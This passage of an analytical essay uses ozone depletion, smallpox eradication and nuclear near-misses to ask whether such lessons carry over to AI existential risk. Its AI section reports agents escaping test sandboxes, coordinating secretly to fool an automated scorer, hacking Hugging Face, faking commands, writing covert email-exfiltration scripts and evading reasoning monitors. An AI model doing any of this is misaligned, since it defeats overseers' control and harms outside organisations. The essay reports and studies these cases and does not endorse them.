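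Luck mattered at the start even in the ozone case, because industry had not chosen chlorine compounds for their effect on the stratosphere. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have chosen bromine compounds instead. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, atom for atom. Crutzen thought bromine compounds would have caused a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

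It is unclear how much harm ozone depletion would have done without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled that scenario, assuming that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. That would have badly harmed crops and health. But it is hard to believe that production would have kept growing for decades while people watched the damage increase, and Newman and colleagues do not claim that humanity would have died out.

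### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught its severe form. In 1967, some 170 years after Edward Jenner introduced vaccination, it still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but gave the effort little money until 1967, when it began an intensified programme under the American doctor Donald Henderson.

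The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of every population. An outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R* of people are immune, where *R* is the number of people each patient would infect in a population with no immunity. If *R* is 5, that threshold is 80 per cent. But in crowded parts of India and Indonesia the disease survived even where officials reported higher coverage, because the people vaccinators missed often lived near one another.

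In late 1966 William Foege and his colleagues in eastern Nigeria did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone. They used radio reports from missionaries to find each outbreak, then vaccinated the patients' contacts and the people around them. This method, called surveillance and containment, can work with far fewer vaccinations than vaccinating everyone. If a team prevents 85 per cent of onward infections, a patient who would have infected five people infects 0.75 on average, and the outbreak dies out. The method worked in Nigeria, and WHO made it central to the campaign elsewhere.

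Better tools also helped eradicate smallpox. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a cheap forked needle used about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods. In India, more than 100,000 workers searched villages house by house. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An expert commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it on 8 May 1980.

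*Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), WHO's official history by Frank Fenner and colleagues, puts the cost of the intensified programme at about 300 million dollars, roughly a third of it from international donors. Smallpox had been costing the world over a billion dollars a year. These figures do not include the harm done to people who were vaccinated by force. The historian Paul Greenough has described how some vaccinators in South Asia broke into homes at night to do this.

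Several features of smallpox and its vaccine made eradication possible. The virus had no animal host. Nearly every patient developed an obvious rash, and patients spread the disease mainly after they were visibly ill. One dose of the vaccine protected people for years, and could still prevent illness if given within a few days of exposure. It also left a scar, so visiting teams could see who had been vaccinated.

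We can test how much these features mattered by looking at other diseases. WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 but gave up on a worldwide timetable in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticide and funding had declined. Earlier campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever also failed, in the case of yellow fever partly because monkeys carry the virus. The polio campaign began in 1988 and missed its 2000 target by decades. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so health workers can't find the virus by looking for the sick. Smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated, and anyone who uses it as a precedent should also count the campaigns that failed.

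Smallpox was also never a threat to the whole species. Most people who caught it survived, and the survivors were usually immune for life. Humanity lived with it for many centuries. Even in the Americas after 1492, where it was new and arrived with war and other diseases, some people in most regions survived. Eradication ended an enormous harm, but the campaign could fail in one district and try again without risking human extinction.

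Eradicating smallpox has not removed the danger completely. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died after catching the virus from a university laboratory. The Soviet Union, which had given well over a billion doses of vaccine to the eradication campaign, also produced smallpox as a weapon. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the virus. Because countries have stopped routine vaccination, people would have far less immunity to a release today than in 1970.

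### Nuclear arsenals and treaties

Nuclear weapons are the most important of the three cases, and they remain an unsolved problem. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, some 83 per cent below the peak of around 70,000 in 1986. But that total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 warheads were in stockpiles available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, according to SIPRI's summary of the same research, also titled *World nuclear forces*.

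Treaties helped bring about the earlier cuts. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of these weapons to new states. American and Soviet leaders agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range forces in 1991. The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much, since it made large arsenals seem unnecessary.

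Much of this structure is now gone. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*). China now has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Arms control, like the Flemish dykes, shows that a society can stop reducing a danger even though it still knows how.

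### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine *B-59* near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were suffering from extreme heat and had lost contact with Moscow. The submarine surfaced and later left the area. Historians accept these facts.

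Accounts disagree about how close the crew came to firing. In the popular version, which Nautilus tells, the other two senior officers wanted to launch the torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov vetoed it. Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who spoke about it decades later. But Orlov described a consultation rather than a vote of two against one. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, angrily ordered the torpedo made ready, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. The captain of another submarine on the mission doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low over it and fired their guns nearby. We also can't know whether one nuclear torpedo at sea would have led to a general war.

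The second case happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a warning centre south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

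The false alarm is well established, but Petrov's importance is debatable. He could not launch anything himself, and the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig has argued that Soviet leaders would probably have waited for confirmation from radar or for actual explosions before retaliating. But the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations were very tense. If Petrov had reported a real attack, tired and frightened leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

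### Did luck or control prevent nuclear war?

Benoît Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people are too confident that they can control nuclear crises, partly because they have failed to learn from past ones. He studies France as an acute example, including how the French experienced the Cuban crisis. Pelopidas calls an outcome lucky if disaster was avoided even though the practices meant to control the weapons failed or played no part in avoiding it. If analysts count such outcomes as successful management, they grow more confident after near-disasters that should worry them.

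Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) adds that safeguards can create danger. Two days before the *B-59* incident, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

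By contrast, Bruno Tertrais reviewed several dozen nuclear crises and technical incidents in a 2017 article and concluded that the world had rarely, if ever, been on the brink of nuclear war. Leaders were cautious because they knew what such a war would do, and when one safeguard failed, several independent ones usually remained. In 1962, for example, John F. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, and Nikita Khrushchev turned back ships and offered a deal. On this view, Petrov's judgement was one of the safeguards, because armies put trained people in warning centres so that someone can question the machines.

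Famous remarks about luck are weaker evidence than they seem. Hatfield's *Luck in war* contrasts Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, who said of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that "we lucked out", with Donald Rumsfeld, who denied that luck won the Cold War. Both could be right, because McNamara meant one crisis and Rumsfeld the whole conflict. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson attributed the outcome in 1962 to "plain dumb luck", but he had urged Kennedy to bomb the missile sites. He largely meant that Kennedy had succeeded with a policy Acheson thought too weak.

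Luck and deterrence can also work together. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott describe three ways chance enters a nuclear crisis: accidents, leaders' limited self-control, and their limited control over others. Leaders can use this uncertainty to put pressure on an opponent. If deterrence works this way, the fear that made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful depended partly on a real chance of losing control. Safety then can't be credited to deterrence alone, because deterrence needs some of the danger to work.

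### What evidence could separate luck from skill?

One useful test is to count how many false alarms get past each check. Suppose there are four independent checks and each stops nine alarms in ten. Out of 1,000 false alarms, 100 should pass the first check, 10 the second and one the third. If many more than one reach the fourth check, the checks are weaker than people believed or tend to fail together.

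In 1980 the senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on 18 months of false alarms in the United States. Officers had dealt with about 3,700 routinely. About 150 others were more serious, and four of these led to a higher alert for bomber crews or missile units. That is roughly one alarm in a thousand, and none reached the point where a president had to decide whether to retaliate. This is good evidence that the early checks worked. But two of the four alerts came from the same faulty computer chip, three days apart, which is a poor record of learning. We also can't tell from these figures how well the last check, the president's decision, works, since it was never needed. We have no comparable count for the Soviet Union, whose satellites produced the alarm that Petrov faced.

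Another test is whether the outcome depended on who was on duty. Petrov said that his colleagues, who had a more purely military training, might have reported an attack. Researchers could give many trained officers the same ambiguous warning in an exercise and see how they respond. If 95 in 100 doubt the warning, we should credit training and common sense. If only half do, Petrov's presence was lucky. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, but it would be better evidence than one man's memory.

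In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (edited by Scouras, 2021), a collection that also includes historical case studies, Martin Hellman recommends probabilistic risk analysis. Engineers use this method for nuclear power stations, breaking a possible accident into steps and estimating the chance of each. Hellman admits that the method needs changes, because a crisis can be more or less severe, while a pump either works or fails. How far decades without nuclear war should lower such estimates is a separate statistical problem.

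All these tests need better records. Governments, especially those of Russia, China, India and Pakistan, keep many incidents secret, so the known list is probably too short. Witnesses and journalists also have reasons to make incidents sound more dramatic than they were. More open archives could therefore raise or lower the estimate. For now, safeguards and cautious leaders deserve much of the credit, but leaders' caution could not have directly controlled the nuclear weapon in the *B-59* incident, because Washington did not know about it and Moscow could not reach the submarine.

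### How the three cases compare

| | Ozone depletion | Smallpox | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to effective action | 13 years to the first treaty limits on production, 16 to an agreed phase-out | 18 years from the decision to eradicate to the last natural case | 18 years from the first bombs to a test ban, over 40 to large cuts, and only minutes in a false alarm |
| Number of actors | A few dozen producers, and eventually every government | Dozens of affected countries and hundreds of thousands of workers | Two states at first and nine now, plus the officers who handle weapons and warnings |
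| Reversibility | Ozone recovers over several decades | Deaths are permanent, but teams can contain an outbreak | Deaths and ruined cities are permanent, and recovery could take generations |
| Would a single failure have been final? | No, because a bad year added limited damage | No, because teams could return to a missed outbreak | Possibly for the countries involved, and less likely for humanity |

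The last entry depends on how bad a nuclear war would be. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a full war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion people to starve. Other researchers expect less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Even under the higher estimate, billions of people would survive, so a nuclear war would more likely be a global catastrophe than an existential one, unless the survivors could never rebuild.

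Governments can learn some things between nuclear crises. Slow communication between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 worried both governments enough that they set up a direct line the next year. Between crises, reducing the risk of nuclear war resembles the work to protect the ozone layer, in which people saw a problem and had time to correct it. Once an alarm has started, though, they have to rely on the safeguards already in place.

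## Does learning from past threats carry over to technologies that may allow no second try?

Plague boards, Dutch water boards and the governments behind the ozone treaty made mistakes and later corrected them, which was possible because no single mistake was fatal to everyone. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that some new technologies won't allow mistakes to be corrected, so past successes are weak evidence of how well we will handle these technologies. Others expect the harms to come gradually enough for people to learn from them. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. How companies and governments responded is an early and limited test of both views.

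### When the first error is final

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He pointed out that people learned to handle risk from dangers such as wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents, epidemics and wars. These dangers recurred, and even the worst of them left humanity standing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error works only if people survive an error and can do better next time.
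2. After an existential catastrophe, nobody is in a position to do better.
3. So we can't rely on trial and error against existential catastrophes, and have to foresee and prevent them.

We can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, but we may be able to learn about the danger beforehand from smaller accidents. If a pathogen escapes from a laboratory and kills ten people, the rules can be tightened before a worse one escapes. How much this helps depends on whether small errors happen before large ones and resemble them.

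Toby Ord makes a related point about governments in *The Precipice*:

1. Governments usually decide how much to spend on a danger, and how strictly to regulate it, from the harm it has already done.
2. No existential catastrophe can have happened before the one they need to prevent.
3. So they will do too little unless they act before there is any such harm to point to.

Ord accepts that acting early will sometimes mean paying for protection against a danger that turns out not to be real. Governments have occasionally acted early. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, although none that size had struck in recorded history, and by 2011 it had succeeded. But the search was cheap, and astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, which made the danger easy to imagine. No industry profited from asteroids either, and acting early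 is much harder when the danger comes from a profitable product.

### Superintelligence and compressed decades

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task.

1. Engineers can safely test and correct an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people.
2. Methods that control a weak AI may fail on a superintelligent one, which will have options that no weak AI ever had.
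3. If the methods fail then, the AI will resist correction and kill everyone.
4. So the methods have to work the first time they really matter, and with present techniques they almost certainly won't.

They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't go and repair it if it breaks on the way to Mars.

Critics reply that AI improves in steps, so engineers can use each version to learn about the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some version will still be the first that could take over, and nobody can safely test what it would do with that opportunity. I think they are right that there will be an untested step, but we can't infer from this how large it will be. Most of the lessons should carry over if the new version differs only slightly from the last, but far fewer will if AI systems do much of the research themselves and capabilities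 jump within months.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are worried mainly about speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue:

1. AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.
2. Human institutions would not speed up nearly as much.
3. Some of the decisions that this progress forces on people would be urgent and hard to reverse.
4. So institutions that coped with earlier changes could be too slow, and people should prepare for some of these decisions now.

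If events moved ten times faster than usual, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would last about 31 hours. If governments still took 13 years to respond to a warning, as they did with CFCs, 130 years' worth of new technology would arrive in the meantime.

This argument doesn't depend on any error being irreversible. People could survive every accident and still fall behind, as Strasbourg did during the floods of 1343. But the tenfold figure is a forecast, and physical experiments, factory building and customers' habits could all slow the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AI could help institutions, for example by checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty, but they worry that some dangers will arrive before that help does.

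### Why there may be time to learn

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the acceleration will be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, and because their mistakes can have serious consequences. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to respond to one harm before the next arrives.

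They recommend resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as fixing software faster, requiring companies to report incidents, and giving an AI access only to what it needs for its task. They concede that they can't rule out a catastrophe caused by an AI with harmful goals, but they consider it speculative and prefer measures that would help whether or not the speculation is correct.

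A small accident can help prevent one that allows no second try only if it comes first, people notice it and identify the cause, and they act before the technology changes so much that the remedy no longer works. Aviation meets these conditions unusually well. After two Comet jets broke up in 1954, British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Engineers used the findings to design later jets. The lesson lasted because metal fatigues in much the same way in every aircraft, whether or not it is being tested. AI agents, by contrast, may behave differently when they detect a test, and a new model can find ways around a barrier that stopped the old one.

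### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Which historical evidence applies to AI depends on how a catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an accumulative one. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce each other for years. Society becomes more fragile until a shock it could once have survived, such as an attack on power grids, causes it to collapse permanently.

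Tainter, Turchin and Kemp describe this second process in past societies. Their work suggests watching for rising costs, conflict within the elite and falling public support, as well as dangerous machines. But past societies usually weakened over generations, while AI might do the damage in a decade or two. Past collapses also left other societies standing, whereas an accumulative existential catastrophe would have to leave nobody able to rebuild.

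Collapse studies are much less useful for understanding a decisive catastrophe. The closest parallel is probably the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. But the Spaniards needed local allies to win and local labour afterwards, which gave them a reason to keep people alive, while a superintelligent AI might not need anyone. No state in MOROS faced such an opponent, and none of the downturns that archaeologists have measured involved one.

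### Which routes to safety have a precedent?

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity could survive AI, which allow a more detailed search for historical parallels. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it that powerful. With alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. With oversight, some powerful AI has goals that do give it a reason to destroy us, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

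| Route | Closest historical parallel | Where the parallel breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Small groups can't build nuclear bombs, partly because the materials are so hard to make | This is a lucky fact of physics, not something people learned |
| Cultural plateau | The ban on chemical weapons and the taboo against human cloning | Some states have broken the chemical weapons ban, and AI is far more profitable |
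| Alignment | Rulers who kept rivals loyal by sharing power, as in Britain in 1832 | The rivals were people, with roughly equal abilities and similar needs |
| Oversight | Dyke inspections, plague boards and nuclear warning systems | These sometimes failed, and people recovered |

Most of the parallels in the table are mine, although Cappelen and colleagues mention chemical weapons and cloning. They also suggest that AI accidents could lead to a ban. A larger accident is more likely to lead to one but less likely to happen. It must also be clear that an AI caused the accident and that engineers could not have prevented it with a small adjustment.

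Cappelen and colleagues give two examples of accidents that held back a technology. They say the *Hindenburg* fire ended the development of airships, and that the accident at Three Mile Island, which hurt nobody, made nuclear plants much harder to build in the United States. Both examples are weak evidence about AI because the technologies were already in trouble. Aeroplanes were overtaking airships by 1937, and American utilities had been cancelling reactors before 1979 because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. An accident may be enough to finish off a technology in that position, but AI is not in that position. As Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most polluting machines.

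Cappelen and colleagues also describe a "Crucial Scenario", in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. On this account, preventing accidents can remove the warnings that people need. Cappelen and colleagues want people to make better use of accidents and near-accidents when they occur. They don't conclude that we should let accidents happen, since an accident would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban.

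On oversight, they argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human inspector or an off switch, and that small chances of failure add up. They want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and no known institution has gone that long without a serious failure. A ban or an inspection regime that lasted 50 years would not meet that standard, but it could still give people time to find something better.

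AI alignment has the weakest precedent, and the people working on it say they don't have a solution. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

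OpenAI also let outside investigators work at its offices for six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. According to Greenblatt's summary, 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

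OpenAI could have learned from several smaller incidents that came before this one. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some gaps and rebuilt the affected service, which unintentionally erased the messages. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

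A small accident did come first, and some people noticed it, but OpenAI repaired the damage without understanding the cause. OpenAI also had safeguards that it wasn't using. It already monitored its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Marseille's health board also left good rules unused in 1720, but it wanted to save money, whereas OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do with fewer restrictions.

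The attack partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because ordinary monitoring and tighter limits on access might well have prevented it. But it counts against their argument from slow diffusion, because the main model involved was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it harmed another company before any customer had adopted it.

We should be cautious about these explanations, because OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers could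 run the models, search the training data and interview staff to find root causes. Air crash investigators have comparable powers by law.

### What changed, and what was binding?

OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. The people on duty are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, which its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents along with six reports. By November it had a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

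Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI named four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would get access to unreleased models, training data or monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The same week, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control.

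| Response | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Only OpenAI, which decided when they began and ended |
| OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown rules | Only OpenAI |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | The parties to the agreements, which no new law required |
| White House accord | Nobody, since the companies signed it voluntarily |
| Finnish and Norwegian call for compulsory testing before release | Nobody, unless countries turn it into law |
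| California's and New York's laws on advanced AI | The two states, but they passed these laws before July |
| California's lawsuit | A court, which had not yet decided the case |

California's law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits before passing the law in 2025. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws may matter a great deal, but neither is a lesson from the July attack.

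Voluntary rules have some value. OpenAI says its response delayed its research at significant cost, and the evaluators now have access that few outsiders had before. Outside the AI industry, several American banks are also adapting by limiting what their AI agents can reach and reviewing how to stop them, according to Hindustan Times. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience. But a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by applying to every producer, and nothing comparable yet applies to AI.

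It is also unsurprising that the attack didn't lead to a ban, given what Cappelen and colleagues say about accidents. An AI clearly caused it, but nobody is known to have died, and OpenAI could point to adjustments that would probably have prevented it. But researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

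### Did incidents recur?

OpenAI says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, a configuration error let a research model in training get past its barriers and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed on 1 October.

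Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

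Other companies also disclosed incidents, though those disclosed after July may have happened earlier. Between July and September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, some of which dated back to April. In one case, a model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests overseen by the same security firm, Irregular, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error in setting up the tests and says the problem took less than a day to fix.

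Lahav's explanation is plausible for those tests, but his firm benefits if people accept it. The explanation also doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked around controls that OpenAI had tested. If careless setup caused most of the incidents, companies can probably learn to avoid it, much as other industries have. But better setup will only delay the next incident if the models' training makes them look for ways around any barriers they meet.

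Incident counts don't settle this. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 reports for July, nearly double June's figure. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These counts include cases where AI systems lied or ignored instructions, and they will rise if more people use agents or journalists pay more attention. They also end before most of the new safeguards were in place, so they can't show whether the safeguards worked.

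A better measure would be how serious the incidents were. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The July agents operated in another company's systems for days. The September model got only limited access, and the email scripts never ran. We would expect this if OpenAI had learned something, but three incidents are too few to show a trend, and we know about them mainly because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

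Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, fears that later incidents will be harder to see. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get. She thinks that within about six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that it could grow as the company hands more of its work to AI. On the Playbook's scale, such an operation would be highly persistent long before it did anything severe. It would also fall between Kasirzadeh's two types, because gradual, concealed preparation could lead to a sudden takeover.

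Some of her evidence is strong. About 7 per cent of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one instruction while running another. Most were obvious trials aimed at the automatic scorer, but the same trick would also affect records that people read. Her judgement that the attack was more than halfway to a full takeover is much harder to check, because nobody knows how to measure that distance. Her six months end around the end of February 2027.

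There are already signs that OpenAI's main remedy could weaken. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests is better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and which shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* draws these findings from OpenAI's own safety documentation and notes that, for now, monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If the trend continues, OpenAI could follow every rule it adopted after July and still become less likely to catch the next incident. The evaluators now working there could check this by planting the same kinds of misbehaviour in tests of each new model and publishing how often the monitors catch it.

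## How should the historical record enter an estimate of existential risk?

Humanity has survived for a long time, and we can work out how unlikely that would be if the yearly risk of extinction were high. We cannot use past existential catastrophes to calculate how often they happen, because none are on record.

### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this method to limit the estimated risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones but excluding dangers that people create. They assumed that humanity's chance of extinction is the same every year, similar to the constant risk that some studies found for empires. If that chance is *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt).

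The oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old, which gives these results:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk per century | Probability of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 82% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | Less than one in a million |

The last column gives the probability of our record if the risk had a given value, not the probability that the risk has that value. Someone who was almost certain beforehand that the risk was high could still think it fairly high after seeing the record. But few people have a reason to start with that belief, so it is sensible to conclude that natural extinction risk is very probably below 1 in 14,000 a year.

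A longer record gives a lower limit. Fossils from Morocco that may also be modern humans are about 315,000 years old, and starting the record at that date lowers the two limits to 1 in 137,000 and 1 in 23,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also start from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, which lowers the 10 per cent limit to 1 in 870,000. This last figure is weaker evidence about our own species than it looks, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does. *Homo* survived those two million years even though *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out.

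They checked their limits against other evidence. The typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how researchers correct for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once in 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits, because by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, almost as often as the highest limit allows for extinction. But most of these eruptions evidently do not cause human extinction. People survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the most severe in two million years, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

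The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown, but they can still help us judge claims about dangers that have. A claim that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year implies that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous. Air travel and crowded cities may have increased the danger, but anyone who makes the claim has to explain an increase that large.

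### Are early humans the right comparison?

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that early humans are the wrong reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a probability). He accepts that hazards such as asteroids have changed little in 200,000 years, but points out that our vulnerability to them has changed enormously.

His clearest example is a solar storm. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and an equally strong one 50,000 years earlier would have harmed nobody. A similar storm today could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. Early humans could have lived through hundreds of such storms, so we can't infer from their survival how well an industrial society would cope. Similarly, a deadly disease could once have killed an isolated group and left no trace, while today it could spread through air travel.

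Natural events can also trigger human-made disasters. An asteroid too small to destroy a city could start a nuclear war if it were mistaken for an attack. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with American warning radar, and officers suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

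He concedes that deep history is useful for some purposes. Because people have lasted so long, probably no common natural event is impossible to survive. Some risks have also fallen, because there are now far more people, living in more places and with better technology.

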